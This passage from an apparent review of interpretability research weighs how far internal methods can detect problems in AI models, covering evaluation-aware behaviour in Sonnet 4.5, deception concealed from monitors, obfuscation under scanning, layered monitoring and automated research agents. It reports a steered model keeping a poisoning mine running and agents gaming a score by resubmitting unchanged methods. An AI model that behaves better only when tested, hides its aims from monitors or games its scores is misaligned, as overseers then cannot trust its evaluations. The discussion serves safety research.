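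Researchers who follow this approach try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. They turn to more complicated methods only if those fail. They need to understand only as much of the model as the task requires, which may be very little.

A method can do well on the proxy and still miss the goal. Suppose a test set contains 100 lies, and in 90 of them the model first writes something like "I should lie now". A detector that looks for such admissions would catch those 90 and miss the 10 careful lies, which are the ones that matter. Google DeepMind raises this problem itself and recommends trying to break one's own proxy, testing on different data, and replacing the task when it stops tracking the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly favourable review, still considers this the approach's main risk.

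*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further, arguing that when researchers pursue both understanding and a metric, the metric ends up guiding their work. Its example is natural language autoencoders, which can invent details and don't show which part of an activation led to which part of the description. The SAE episode is some evidence against this, because measuring performance on a task exposed a weakness that didn't show up in the field's own metrics. But the weakness was clear only on unfamiliar prompts, so a test without them would have missed it.

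### Changing what someone does

Orgad and colleagues propose actionability as a standard for the whole field. They call a finding actionable if it informs a decision that people would not otherwise have made and that serves a purpose outside interpretability. They grade findings by how precisely researchers specify the action and how well they have tested it, so a claim like "this could inform safety research" scores low on both.

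Their standard covers more people than Nanda's. A radiologist needs to know whether an AI's diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a regulator needs a summary of the whole system. A statement such as "layers 7 and 9 interact" helps neither. Orgad and colleagues also want methods for changing a model to beat prompting and fine-tuning, work across models and settings, and leave unrelated behaviour alone. For instance, if researchers claim that a neuron controls the sentiment of a review, changing that neuron should alter the review's tone but not its facts.

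Few findings meet these criteria so far. Prompting and fine-tuning often steer language models better than interpretability methods do. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable. Some of the best successes come from outside mechanistic interpretability. Agia and colleagues, for example, estimated how individual demonstrations in a robot's training data affected its performance. They got state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the data by dropping the harmful demonstrations. This method is clearly actionable, but it traces behaviour to the data and explains little of the computation in between.

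The phrase "would not have made without it" matters because developers fix many problems without looking inside the model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began to flatter users extremely. People noticed the problem from its answers, and OpenAI fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or particular activations. Potts, who works on interpretability himself, says he would have found the safety case for the field convincing if interpretability had played a meaningful part in this case.

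Actionability can mislead because a change can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Explanations can also influence people without helping them. Orgad and colleagues cite evidence that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance on a task, so they want experiments that compare the decisions people make with and without explanations.

### Finding the cause of a known failure

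In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues for deeper understanding partly by analogy with debugging. He compares testing a model from outside to adding print statements to a faulty program, where each experiment yields a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. With a proper debugger, a programmer can watch the program run and may discover several false assumptions at once. Gao expects deeper understanding to help most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be hiding its aims.

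To meet this standard, researchers have to find the real cause of a failure faster than they could without the tool. They can ignore most of the model, but they need every part that contributes to the failure. Gao warns against fixes that work for unknown reasons, because nobody can tell when they will stop working. He compares them to changing vaguely relevant settings in a broken program until it runs.

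The web agent that invented page elements shows that a tool can correct a failure without diagnosing it. Steering fixed most of the invented actions. Adjusting components worked less well, with one combination of attention heads and MLP blocks fixing 5.9 per cent of the invented actions and spoiling 27.6 per cent of the valid ones. Aghzal and colleagues showed that the list of available actions influenced the model's choice, but not which property of the list caused the errors. If someone only wanted the agent to work, a few lines of ordinary code could check each action against the list and have the model choose again if the action isn't there. A diagnosis would be worth the effort if it helped with failures that such a check can't catch.

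Gao's goal is still full understanding, and he doesn't offer debugging as a substitute. A commenter on his essay objects that a plan for better debugging wouldn't look much like a plan to understand everything. Debugging can start from a known failure and work backwards, while full understanding also requires an account of the parts that seem to be working.

### The brain scan, in numbers

Amodei's "brain scan" would check a model for problems that nobody has yet noticed, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and flaws that let users get past its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, fix the problems they found and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI before and after treatment. Amodei says Anthropic wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

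He doesn't quantify "reliably" or "most". Suppose, for example, that auditors list 10,000 behaviours a model might have, and 100 of them are real problems. If the scan detects 95 per cent of the real problems and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other 9,900 behaviours, it catches 95 problems, misses 5 and raises 99 false alarms.

Different decisions depend on different parts of this result. A manager deciding how many investigators to hire needs the total number of alarms, 194, which would take 388 days to check at two days each. An engineer deciding whether to retrain the model because of one alarm needs the share of alarms that are real, which is only 49 per cent. Someone worried about one particular behaviour can be reassured if the scan raised no alarm for it, because the chance that it is a real problem falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000.

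A decision about release depends most on the five problems the scan misses and how serious they are. Five cases of mild flattery might be acceptable, but one willingness to help build a biological weapon would not be. If the scan has an independent 95 per cent chance of catching each problem, it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of catching all 100. A scan can therefore be excellent by Amodei's standard and still fall far short of guaranteeing that a model has no dangerous behaviour.

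The same scan also looks better or worse depending on how many problems the model has:

| Real problems among 10,000 behaviours | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 99.9 | 9% |

As developers fix more problems, false alarms make up a growing share of the scan's alarms. Investigators who find nothing wrong nine times out of ten may start to dismiss alarms, including real ones.

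In practice, nobody knows which row applies. Auditors can investigate all 194 alarms and confirm that 95 are real, but this doesn't tell them how many problems the scan missed. It missed five if it detects 95 per cent of problems, but 95 if it detects only half. To measure the detection rate, researchers need models whose problems they already know, usually because someone planted them. Even on models with planted problems, the best tool in AuditBench succeeded in only 58 per cent of runs.

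Auditors could try to estimate the total with a second scan, as ecologists do when they catch fish from the same lake twice and count how many turn up both times. If the second scan finds 80 problems, and 76 of them are among the first scan's 95, the estimate is:

95 × 80 / 76 = 100

This works only if the two scans miss problems for unrelated reasons. If the model has another 50 problems that neither scan can detect, the estimate is still 100. The estimate also leaves out any behaviour that nobody thought to put on the list.

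"Reliably" is ambiguous too. Suppose a scan catches 60 of the 100 problems each time it runs. If it catches a random 60, five runs will find about 99 of them, but false alarms, if also random, would rise from 99 in one run to about 485 over all five. If it always catches the same 60, running it again will find no more. A company could describe both scans as detecting most problems.

Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that acting on an interpretability signal encourages obfuscation. If developers retrain a model until the scan is clean, they may fix some problems but only hide others from it. Amodei's cycle of scanning and treating therefore needs at least one test that developers never use to guide the treatment.

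### One finding under five standards

The clearest result from the audit of Sonnet 4.5 was that subtracting directions for test recognition could make the model misbehave. This finding meets some of the five standards well and others poorly.

Anthropic's steering result counts as a verified prediction, with limits. If recognising a test contributes to good behaviour, suppressing that recognition should increase misbehaviour, and it did in some of Anthropic's invented scenarios. The idea came from exploration, as Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. But the result also held in a different setting. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 50 longer audits in which an AI agent set up the scenarios. In one, with a single direction suppressed, the model was running a mine and kept production going after learning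 that toxic run-off was poisoning nearby villages. The increase in misbehaviour came mostly from going along with harmful instructions, and the model didn't pursue harmful aims of its own. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering also reduced test-dependent behaviour in a model that Hua and colleagues had trained to act differently under evaluation.

No explanation of the mechanism has passed such a test. Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand how recognising an evaluation affects the model's behaviour. The model might be behaving well strategically, or the thought of being evaluated might remind it of its ethical principles. Both explanations predict that suppressing this recognition will increase misbehaviour.

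The finding is strongest on usefulness. Nanda's team presents it as a good example of its approach, because Sonnet 4.5 stood in for future models that will be even better at recognising tests. Writing more realistic tests, the obvious alternative, is very difficult, whereas steering needed only a pair of short prompts. However, silence about tests doesn't prove that the steering has fully worked, because several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Google DeepMind adds that researchers shouldn't choose directions for the amount of misbehaviour they produce, since that is what they are trying to measure.

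It is less clear how actionable the audit was. Orgad and colleagues list it among their examples of concrete, well-tested work, and it led Anthropic to call for more realistic tests and for routine examination of models' internals before release. But these are mostly changes to how people test models, and Anthropic still judged Sonnet 4.5 very likely to be among the most trustworthy systems released so far. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. The evaluator based that major decision on what the model wrote.

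As debugging, the finding is partly successful. The fault was in the test, and steering confirmed that the model's recognition of the test affected its score. The researchers also found that some of the relevant features had become more active on such tests as training progressed. They didn't find out which computation linked recognition to behaviour, or what a working test would have shown.

The finding fails as a diagnosis. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so they did not learn how often the method would find an unknown problem or raise a false alarm. In the earlier copy of the model, the features' natural strength only weakly predicted misaligned answers, so a scan that relied on it would have missed many of them or flagged many good ones. The direction might still be useful as one part of a scan, to check whether the model behaves normally while auditors run the other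 tests.

### Are weaker standards an excuse?

One objection is that researchers aimed to understand neural networks completely, failed, and then redefined success as something they could achieve. The history of Nanda's team gives this some support, since the team used to pursue near-complete reverse engineering and changed course after finding the progress disappointing. It says openly that its current proposal isn't really mechanistic interpretability but something broader. A commenter on Gao's essay makes a related complaint about the ambitious approach, seeing no reason to keep calling it ambitious if "full understanding" comes to mean answers that are more robust but still unproven.

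But the new standards aren't always easier to meet. SAEs seemed successful until the standard changed, and then they were a disappointment, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people were changing standards to make excuses. Google DeepMind also wants to judge ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks, and says it can't rule out that such work will eventually succeed.

Supporters of partial understanding also point to other fields. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Amodei notes that people understand economies and the development of the brain in principle but not in detail, and sometimes control such systems anyway. Potts observes that biologists aren't discouraged by systems that should be harder to understand than neural networks, which people built themselves. But he also warns against settling for too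 little, comparing AI without scientific theories to epidemiology without genetics or structural engineering without models of wind.

The comparison with medicine is weakest on the points that matter most for safety. Doctors have checked scans against surgery or later outcomes for millions of people with similar bodies. Auditors have few confirmed cases of serious problems that arose naturally in AI models, and companies replace the models within months. A tumour also looks the same whether or not it is being scanned, whereas Sonnet 4.5 behaved better partly because it detected that it was being tested. If Potts had to stake his livelihood on a model's safety, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those outside tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

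## Can partial understanding rule out a hidden danger?

Auditors can show that a model has a dangerous tendency by finding one clear case of it. To rule one out, they have to account for everything that could produce it, because the tendency could lie in whatever they can't explain.

In the audit of Qwen3-32B, for example, Cammarata couldn't explain 2 to 4 per cent of the neuron poles, which is at least 65,000. Transluce found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control grammatical agreement in a Llama model. If a harmful behaviour needed a similar number, Qwen's unexplained poles would be enough for 650 such behaviours. The audit can't rule these out, though there may be none.

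Some of the field's largest hopes nevertheless depend on showing that a danger is absent. Amodei notes that people can currently learn that a model is open to jailbreaks, tricks that get it past its safeguards, only by finding one that works. He suggests that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. But Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

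### Nanda's argument about deception

In May 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability won't reliably show whether a highly advanced AI is deceiving people. He was answering an argument that he used to accept. A sufficiently capable deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, so good behaviour proves little. Faking its internal computations seems much harder, so investigators should rely on those instead. Nanda agrees about the behaviour. But he thinks this argument is strict about the flaws of outside testing while assuming that internal methods have none as serious. He gives six reasons to doubt that:

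- The tools miss things. SAEs and transcoders leave errors, and researchers misread some of the features they find.
- Researchers can't tell how much they have missed, because they have no independent record of what the model computes.
- Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long, messy tail of special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure.
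- Proving absence would require understanding nearly all of the model, and it is unclear whether 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent would be enough.
- Most of the best results come from toy models or outdated language models. Applying the methods to larger ones will probably require a lot of work by AI systems, which make their own mistakes.
- A capable AI might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

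He concludes that neither internal nor outside methods are on course to be highly reliable for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Better tools would weaken some of these reasons, and Nanda calls scaling a tractable problem. The difficulty of proving absence is more lasting, because it applies to any method that leaves something unexplained. Nanda isn't very confident in his forecast, and says that a new way of training models, or large numbers of AI researchers working on interpretability, could overturn it. He is also more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't.

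One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden there. Nanda disagreed, given what researchers currently count as understanding. For instance, the exact strengths of the features in an SAE's reconstruction can carry information that the features' labels don't mention. He said he might agree under a stricter definition, but would still worry about what could emerge from combining many parts that each make sense alone. Discarding the rest also currently reduces performance. Running GPT-4 on its SAE's reconstruction lowered its performance by about as much as removing nine-tenths of its training compute would.

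### Does one answer require the whole model?

The commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* who pointed to self-repair also argues that full understanding is impossible if it means that one person can answer any question about a model, because AI systems absorb too much of the world's detail for anyone to hold in mind. A more modest goal is to answer one question at a time, looking up details as needed. The commenter thinks this fails too, because the person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model overturns the answer.

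Suppose auditors trace a model's refusal to help with weapons to a circuit that recognises such requests. They can't conclude that the model will always refuse unless they also know that nothing else in the model can switch the circuit off or produce weapons instructions without it.

Auditors don't always need to know what a part of the model computes if they can prove a limit on how much it affects the output. For example, if refusing scores 5 points higher than the alternative, and they can prove that all the unexplained parts together shift that lead by at most 1 point, the model will still refuse. The objection is convincing if auditors want certainty and can't prove such a limit.

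### Combining methods that fail differently

Nanda recommends using several imperfect methods together. A probe can screen every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a check that takes more compute, such as having another model read the written reasoning. The summary of his July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin gives a rough target of detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, which should help if other techniques fill the gaps.

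Suppose a probe misses 20 per cent of dangerous cases, a review of the model's reasoning misses 10 per cent, and a behavioural test misses 30 per cent. If they miss cases independently, all three miss only 0.6 per cent (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3). But suppose the model conceals its aims well enough to defeat all three in 5 per cent of dangerous cases, and the earlier rates apply only to the rest. The overall miss rate is then about 5.6 per cent, and improving the methods on the other cases can't bring it below 5.

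There is some evidence that different checks can fail on the same models. In AuditBench, no tool, internal or external, helped much on models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and been strongly trained not to confess it. Anyone who relies on several layers of checks should therefore measure how often they fail together.

Gao also values internal understanding because he expects future AI to look very different from current models. He thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to have one that keeps working, or at least to get a warning before it fails. The commenter who considers full understanding unattainable agrees that many ambitious approaches are more likely to carry over to very different systems.

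The evidence so far is mixed. Researchers used the bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's small sparse model to correctly predict mistakes in ordinary models. But the probe that detected a web agent's invented actions became much less accurate when researchers changed only the format of a list. Nanda says he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models. A deeper explanation may stay accurate for longer than a probe, but researchers can only find out by testing it again on each new model.

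### What a clean test record shows

Outside testing has one advantage over most internal methods, which is that its uncertainty is easy to calculate. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

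Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For the same confidence, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure to rule out a rate of one in a million, and 3 billion to show that a billion conversations would contain fewer than one failure on average.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so it gives no protection against someone who searches for the rare input that causes a failure, or against a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them. Two research programmes aim to do better by using the network's structure.

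### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers whose task was to find the largest of a few numbers. Roughly, attention concentrates on the largest number, and the model copies it to the output. The researchers used explanations of this kind to prove a minimum accuracy for the models.

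The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers there are already about 16.8 million sequences of four (64⁴), and a language model has far too many possible prompts to test them all. A compact proof replaces most of the runs with reasoning about the weights. For instance, if the model always attends more to larger numbers, researchers can check only the hardest sequences for each maximum and, if the model gets those right, infer that it gets the easier ones right too.

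A short proof can guarantee more when the explanation behind it is better. Suppose the copying step puts the right answer 5 points ahead of every rival, but three unexplained parts of the network could each reduce this lead by up to 2 points. The proof has to allow for a total loss of 6 points, so it can't guarantee the right answer, even if the model always gives it. If researchers learn enough about those parts to show that each can reduce the lead by at most 1 point, the right answer stays at least 2 points ahead. The proven accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this worst-case check, so a better explanation raises it.

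Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes a similar result for networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. For 45 per cent of the networks, a new explanation led to a proof that the network was at least 95 per cent accurate, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. Earlier explanations of such networks gave no useful bound.

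Small errors are the main obstacle to using this method on larger networks. If 10,000 unexplained parts can each shift a score by up to 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 100. If the shifts were independent and equally likely to go up or down, the total would typically be 1 or less. A proof can therefore become useless while the model is still reliable. Even a proof of 95 per cent accuracy would allow failures on up to 5 per cent of inputs, which is too many if some of those failures are catastrophic.

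### Estimating rare failures without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, looks for estimates that are accurate on average rather than for proofs, so it doesn't have to assume that every unexplained error is in the unfavorable direction. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how developers might use these estimates. They would build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for kinds of input likely to produce such outputs, and train the model to avoid those outputs. To do this, they need to estimate how often the detector would go off, even when that is too rare to observe.

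ARC gives a simplified example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Observing a catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions separately takes only about 3 million. This estimate requires the conditions to be independent. If they have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

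ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. They would be written in a formal language and could be as long and unreadable as the network's own list of parameters. An algorithm would use them to calculate the estimate. This avoids the objection that no person can hold all of a model's detail in mind, but an auditor couldn't check the explanation by reading it. ARC doesn't require the algorithm to be able to verify the explanation either, and relies instead on a guarantee that the estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training.

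ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has a reasonably short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computing time. The algorithm has to work from the network's structure. If 100 tested inputs all give an output of 1, someone using sampling would infer that most other inputs do too, but ARC's algorithm may not assume this without a structural reason. The explanation also has to help with many different questions, because otherwise it could just contain the answer to one. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much computing time as the training itself.

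Matching sampling is the minimum. ARC expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, because those networks have more structure it can use.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, ARC did as well as sampling on several mathematical problems with random components. One was estimating the probability that a random arrow points to the correct side of every boundary in a randomly placed set. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that also work on random logic problems. ARC also had an early demonstration on random MLPs and had made partial progress on a network with one trained layer.

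The demonstration led to a fuller result the next year, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights without running any inputs through them. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights at each layer to work out the activations' averages, how they vary together and, in versions that use more compute, finer details of their distribution.

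This works well in wide networks because each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input roughly follows a bell curve. If the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a value above 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million. Researchers can calculate that probability without seeing such a value.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that they would outperform it in wider networks.

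The method did especially well on rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, sampling is essentially useless for probabilities well below one divided by the number of samples. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. With the same computation, sampling would produce no such event about 99 per cent of the time. The method outperformed every other one in the comparison until the probabilities fell to around 2 in 100 million.

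But these networks were untrained, and their inputs followed a simple formula. Training gives weights structure that the calculation doesn't account for. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because its weights were no longer random. They expect that handling trained networks will require the training history, so that an algorithm can separate what the network has learned from what is still random. Real text is also a problem because nobody has a formula for it.

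*Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, reports that methods using a model's internals also beat simple sampling in language models, which the team studied before turning to simpler networks. ARC has since started a public contest to improve the algorithms for random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director calls the wider plan "an ambitious bet".

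### A 432-parameter model that nobody can explain

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand networks completely. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on those that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
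|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with 5 of 16 neurons described |

ARC counts a model as explained only if the explanation predicts the model's accuracy. For the smallest model, researchers divided the inputs into regions where the network behaves as a linear formula. They then calculated how far the model's dividing line between "first" and "second" is from the correct one. This gave the model's error rate, about 1 in 13,000, after a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so this approach fails on the 432-parameter model.

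The researchers did find meaningful parts in that model. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one. Others help compute the maximum with a particular number left out. In the sequence 3, 9, 5, for example, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 5, which is the second-largest number. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99 per cent accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to those in their own network, and small errors in their descriptions built up. As a result, they couldn't work out why the trained model is right 95.3 per cent of the time, or when it fails.

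Readers have since described more of the neurons, including how some encode the time since the largest number appeared. Their early descriptions were still not enough to estimate the model's accuracy. ARC would consider matching sampling on this model a major breakthrough.

AlgZoo is strong evidence that labelling a network's parts and finding plausible mechanisms fall far short of full understanding. It is weaker evidence about practical safety work, because an auditor may be able to detect a particular danger without predicting the model's accuracy. Tiny networks may also be unusually hard to interpret for their size, since they have to use the same few neurons for everything.

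### What a safety case could accept

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers start with a claim, such as that a model won't help customers build a biological weapon. They divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Interpretability can support some of these claims even if it can't rule out every danger by itself.

Interpretability is most useful to a safety case when it finds a problem. Researchers can often confirm the finding by experiment, even if they don't trust the tool that suggested it, and developers then have to fix the problem or withdraw their safety claim. Interpretability methods can also test the other evidence in the safety case. If developers cite 3 million trials without a failure, they need some reason to think that the model's good behaviour wasn't due to recognising that it was being tested. Steering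 experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 can help to check this.

A scan that finds nothing deserves less weight, and how much weight it deserves depends on how often it would have found a real problem. Suppose auditors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the scan raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of models without one. A clean result lowers the chance to about 2.3 per cent if the scan detects 80 per cent of hidden goals, but only to about 7.6 per cent if it detects 30 per cent. Auditing games measure the detection rate only for planted goals.

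Developers could also cite a probe that monitors the model during use, as long as they report what it misses and how often the other safeguards miss the same cases. They would have to repeat these measurements whenever the model changes, and continuously if it keeps learning from its users. Nanda expects most tools to keep working after light further training and thinks it would be practical for developers to rebuild them after heavy training.

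For now, a safety case for the most serious dangers would have to rest mainly on something other than interpretability. It could rest on safeguards from AI control research, such as limits on what a model can access, which should work even if the model is trying to cause harm. Developers could then use interpretability to look for attempts to get round those limits.

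## What could speed progress up or hold it back by the mid-2030s?

The faster interpretability improves, the sooner safety cases can stop relying mainly on other safeguards. AI systems could speed up progress most by doing the research themselves. They already do much of the routine work, such as describing neurons, and researchers have begun to test them on harder tasks.

### Agents that explain circuits

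To explain a circuit, a researcher looks at what each part does, guesses its role, and tests the guess by changing the part. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this for 84 small transformers. Other researchers had trained these networks to follow short programs, so the team could work out each part's true role. The team told the agents which parts belonged to each circuit and asked them to label each part with one of five roles, describe it in words, and infer the overall task.

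Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right label for 79 per cent of the 163 parts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 83 per cent of the tasks. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 44 per cent of the time. The written descriptions were weaker, and no model scored above 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gave half marks for a partly correct description.

The stronger models usually made sensible guesses but failed to test them properly. They wrote incomplete test plans, wrote code that crashed, or never settled whether a guess was right. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only 52 per cent of its code ran without an error. AI companies want models to code better for other reasons, so the coding failures may become less common without any effort from interpretability researchers.

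The circuits were also tiny, with about two parts on average. If an agent labels each part correctly 79 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will label every part of a 20-part circuit correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. In a more realistic test, on a Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers, the best agent explained 8 of 10 parts correctly.

Interpretability agents are hard to compare with human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on six published circuits, and the agent looked competitive. But the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the parts of GPT-2 Small's name circuit and their roles without running any experiments. Some of the experts' answers were also doubtful. They had described one attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary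 texts that token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. Letting the agent design its own experiments didn't reliably help. A model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go did about as well.

### Traces for a few cents

For attribution graphs, the bottleneck is instead sorting features into groups by hand, which can take one to two hours per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini for this, at a cost of 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 61 cents for one with about 585 nodes. At 61 cents each, annotating all 5,000 graphs for a 5,000-token agent run would cost about $3,000 instead of taking a researcher 5,000 to 10,000 hours.

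On 15 graphs, the team compared its automatic groups with groups made by people. In one test, another language model read a group's description and picked out the texts that activated the group. It was right about 82 per cent of the time for both kinds of group. The automatic groups did better on a second test, in which features had to be matched to groups by their descriptions, but that test favours them because GPT-5 mini had formed them from descriptions.

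The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew was there. A person tracing a circuit also relies on where each feature sits in the network and which features influence which, but the method ignores both.

### What automated alignment researchers can and can't show

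The most impressive results so far come from a neighbouring field. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on agents that try to fix a model's behaviour rather than explain it. Each of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the literature, proposes a training method and tries it on a small open model for about 30 minutes. It then sees the score, shares it with the other agents and tries again, for up to 48 hours.

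The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. On each, their best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

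This shows how fast agents can work when they have a score worth improving, but interpretability has few such scores. Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to match an algorithm perfectly to networks with random weights, and agents rewarded for that match would probably find such maps quickly. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts by Anthropic's agents as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over to others. Automation will therefore speed up interpretability only as far as researchers can build tests that are hard to pass for the wrong reasons.

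### Who checks a million explanations?

Goodfire sells a research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month, which covers five to ten experiments a week. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he wants users to feel like a professor with a hundred graduate students. A hundred such agents would finish 500 to 1,000 experiments a week. A professor who spent a full 40-hour week checking them would have 2.4 to 4.8 minutes for each one.

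Another language model could do the checking, but the evidence is mixed. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), language models that judged descriptions of neurons passed a statistical test for replacing a human annotator. The result was worse in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), where a language model and a panel of three psychologists each judged 723 candidate features. The psychologists accepted 138. The model accepted 286, including 103 of those 138, so the psychologists rejected almost two-thirds of its choices. The two studies set different tasks, so a model that judges one kind of explanation well may need to be tested again on another.

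Barez and colleagues warn that a model can repeat the same mistake across every feature it explains, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes. They suggest that experts review a random sample of explanations, for example 5 per cent, without knowing which ones automated checks had flagged. For the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder, experts would have to review 1.5 million explanations, which would take 25,000 hours at a minute each.

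A much smaller sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of that figure. But if just 100 of the 30 million labels conceal something dangerous, the same sample has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including any of them.

Some checks don't need a reader. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of attention heads that supposedly did the same job and measured how much the model's output changed. It should hardly change if the heads are equivalent. On four of five tasks, groupings of heads that did better on this test also tended to agree more with the experts' groupings. Barez and colleagues also recommend planting features designed to mislead the explaining model and checking whether they do.

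### Shaping a model while it learns

Developers could also try to train models that are easier to understand. Weight-sparse training does this, but it takes too much compute for frontier models. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes an approach that needs less compute, keeps ordinary architectures and controls what the model learns from each example.

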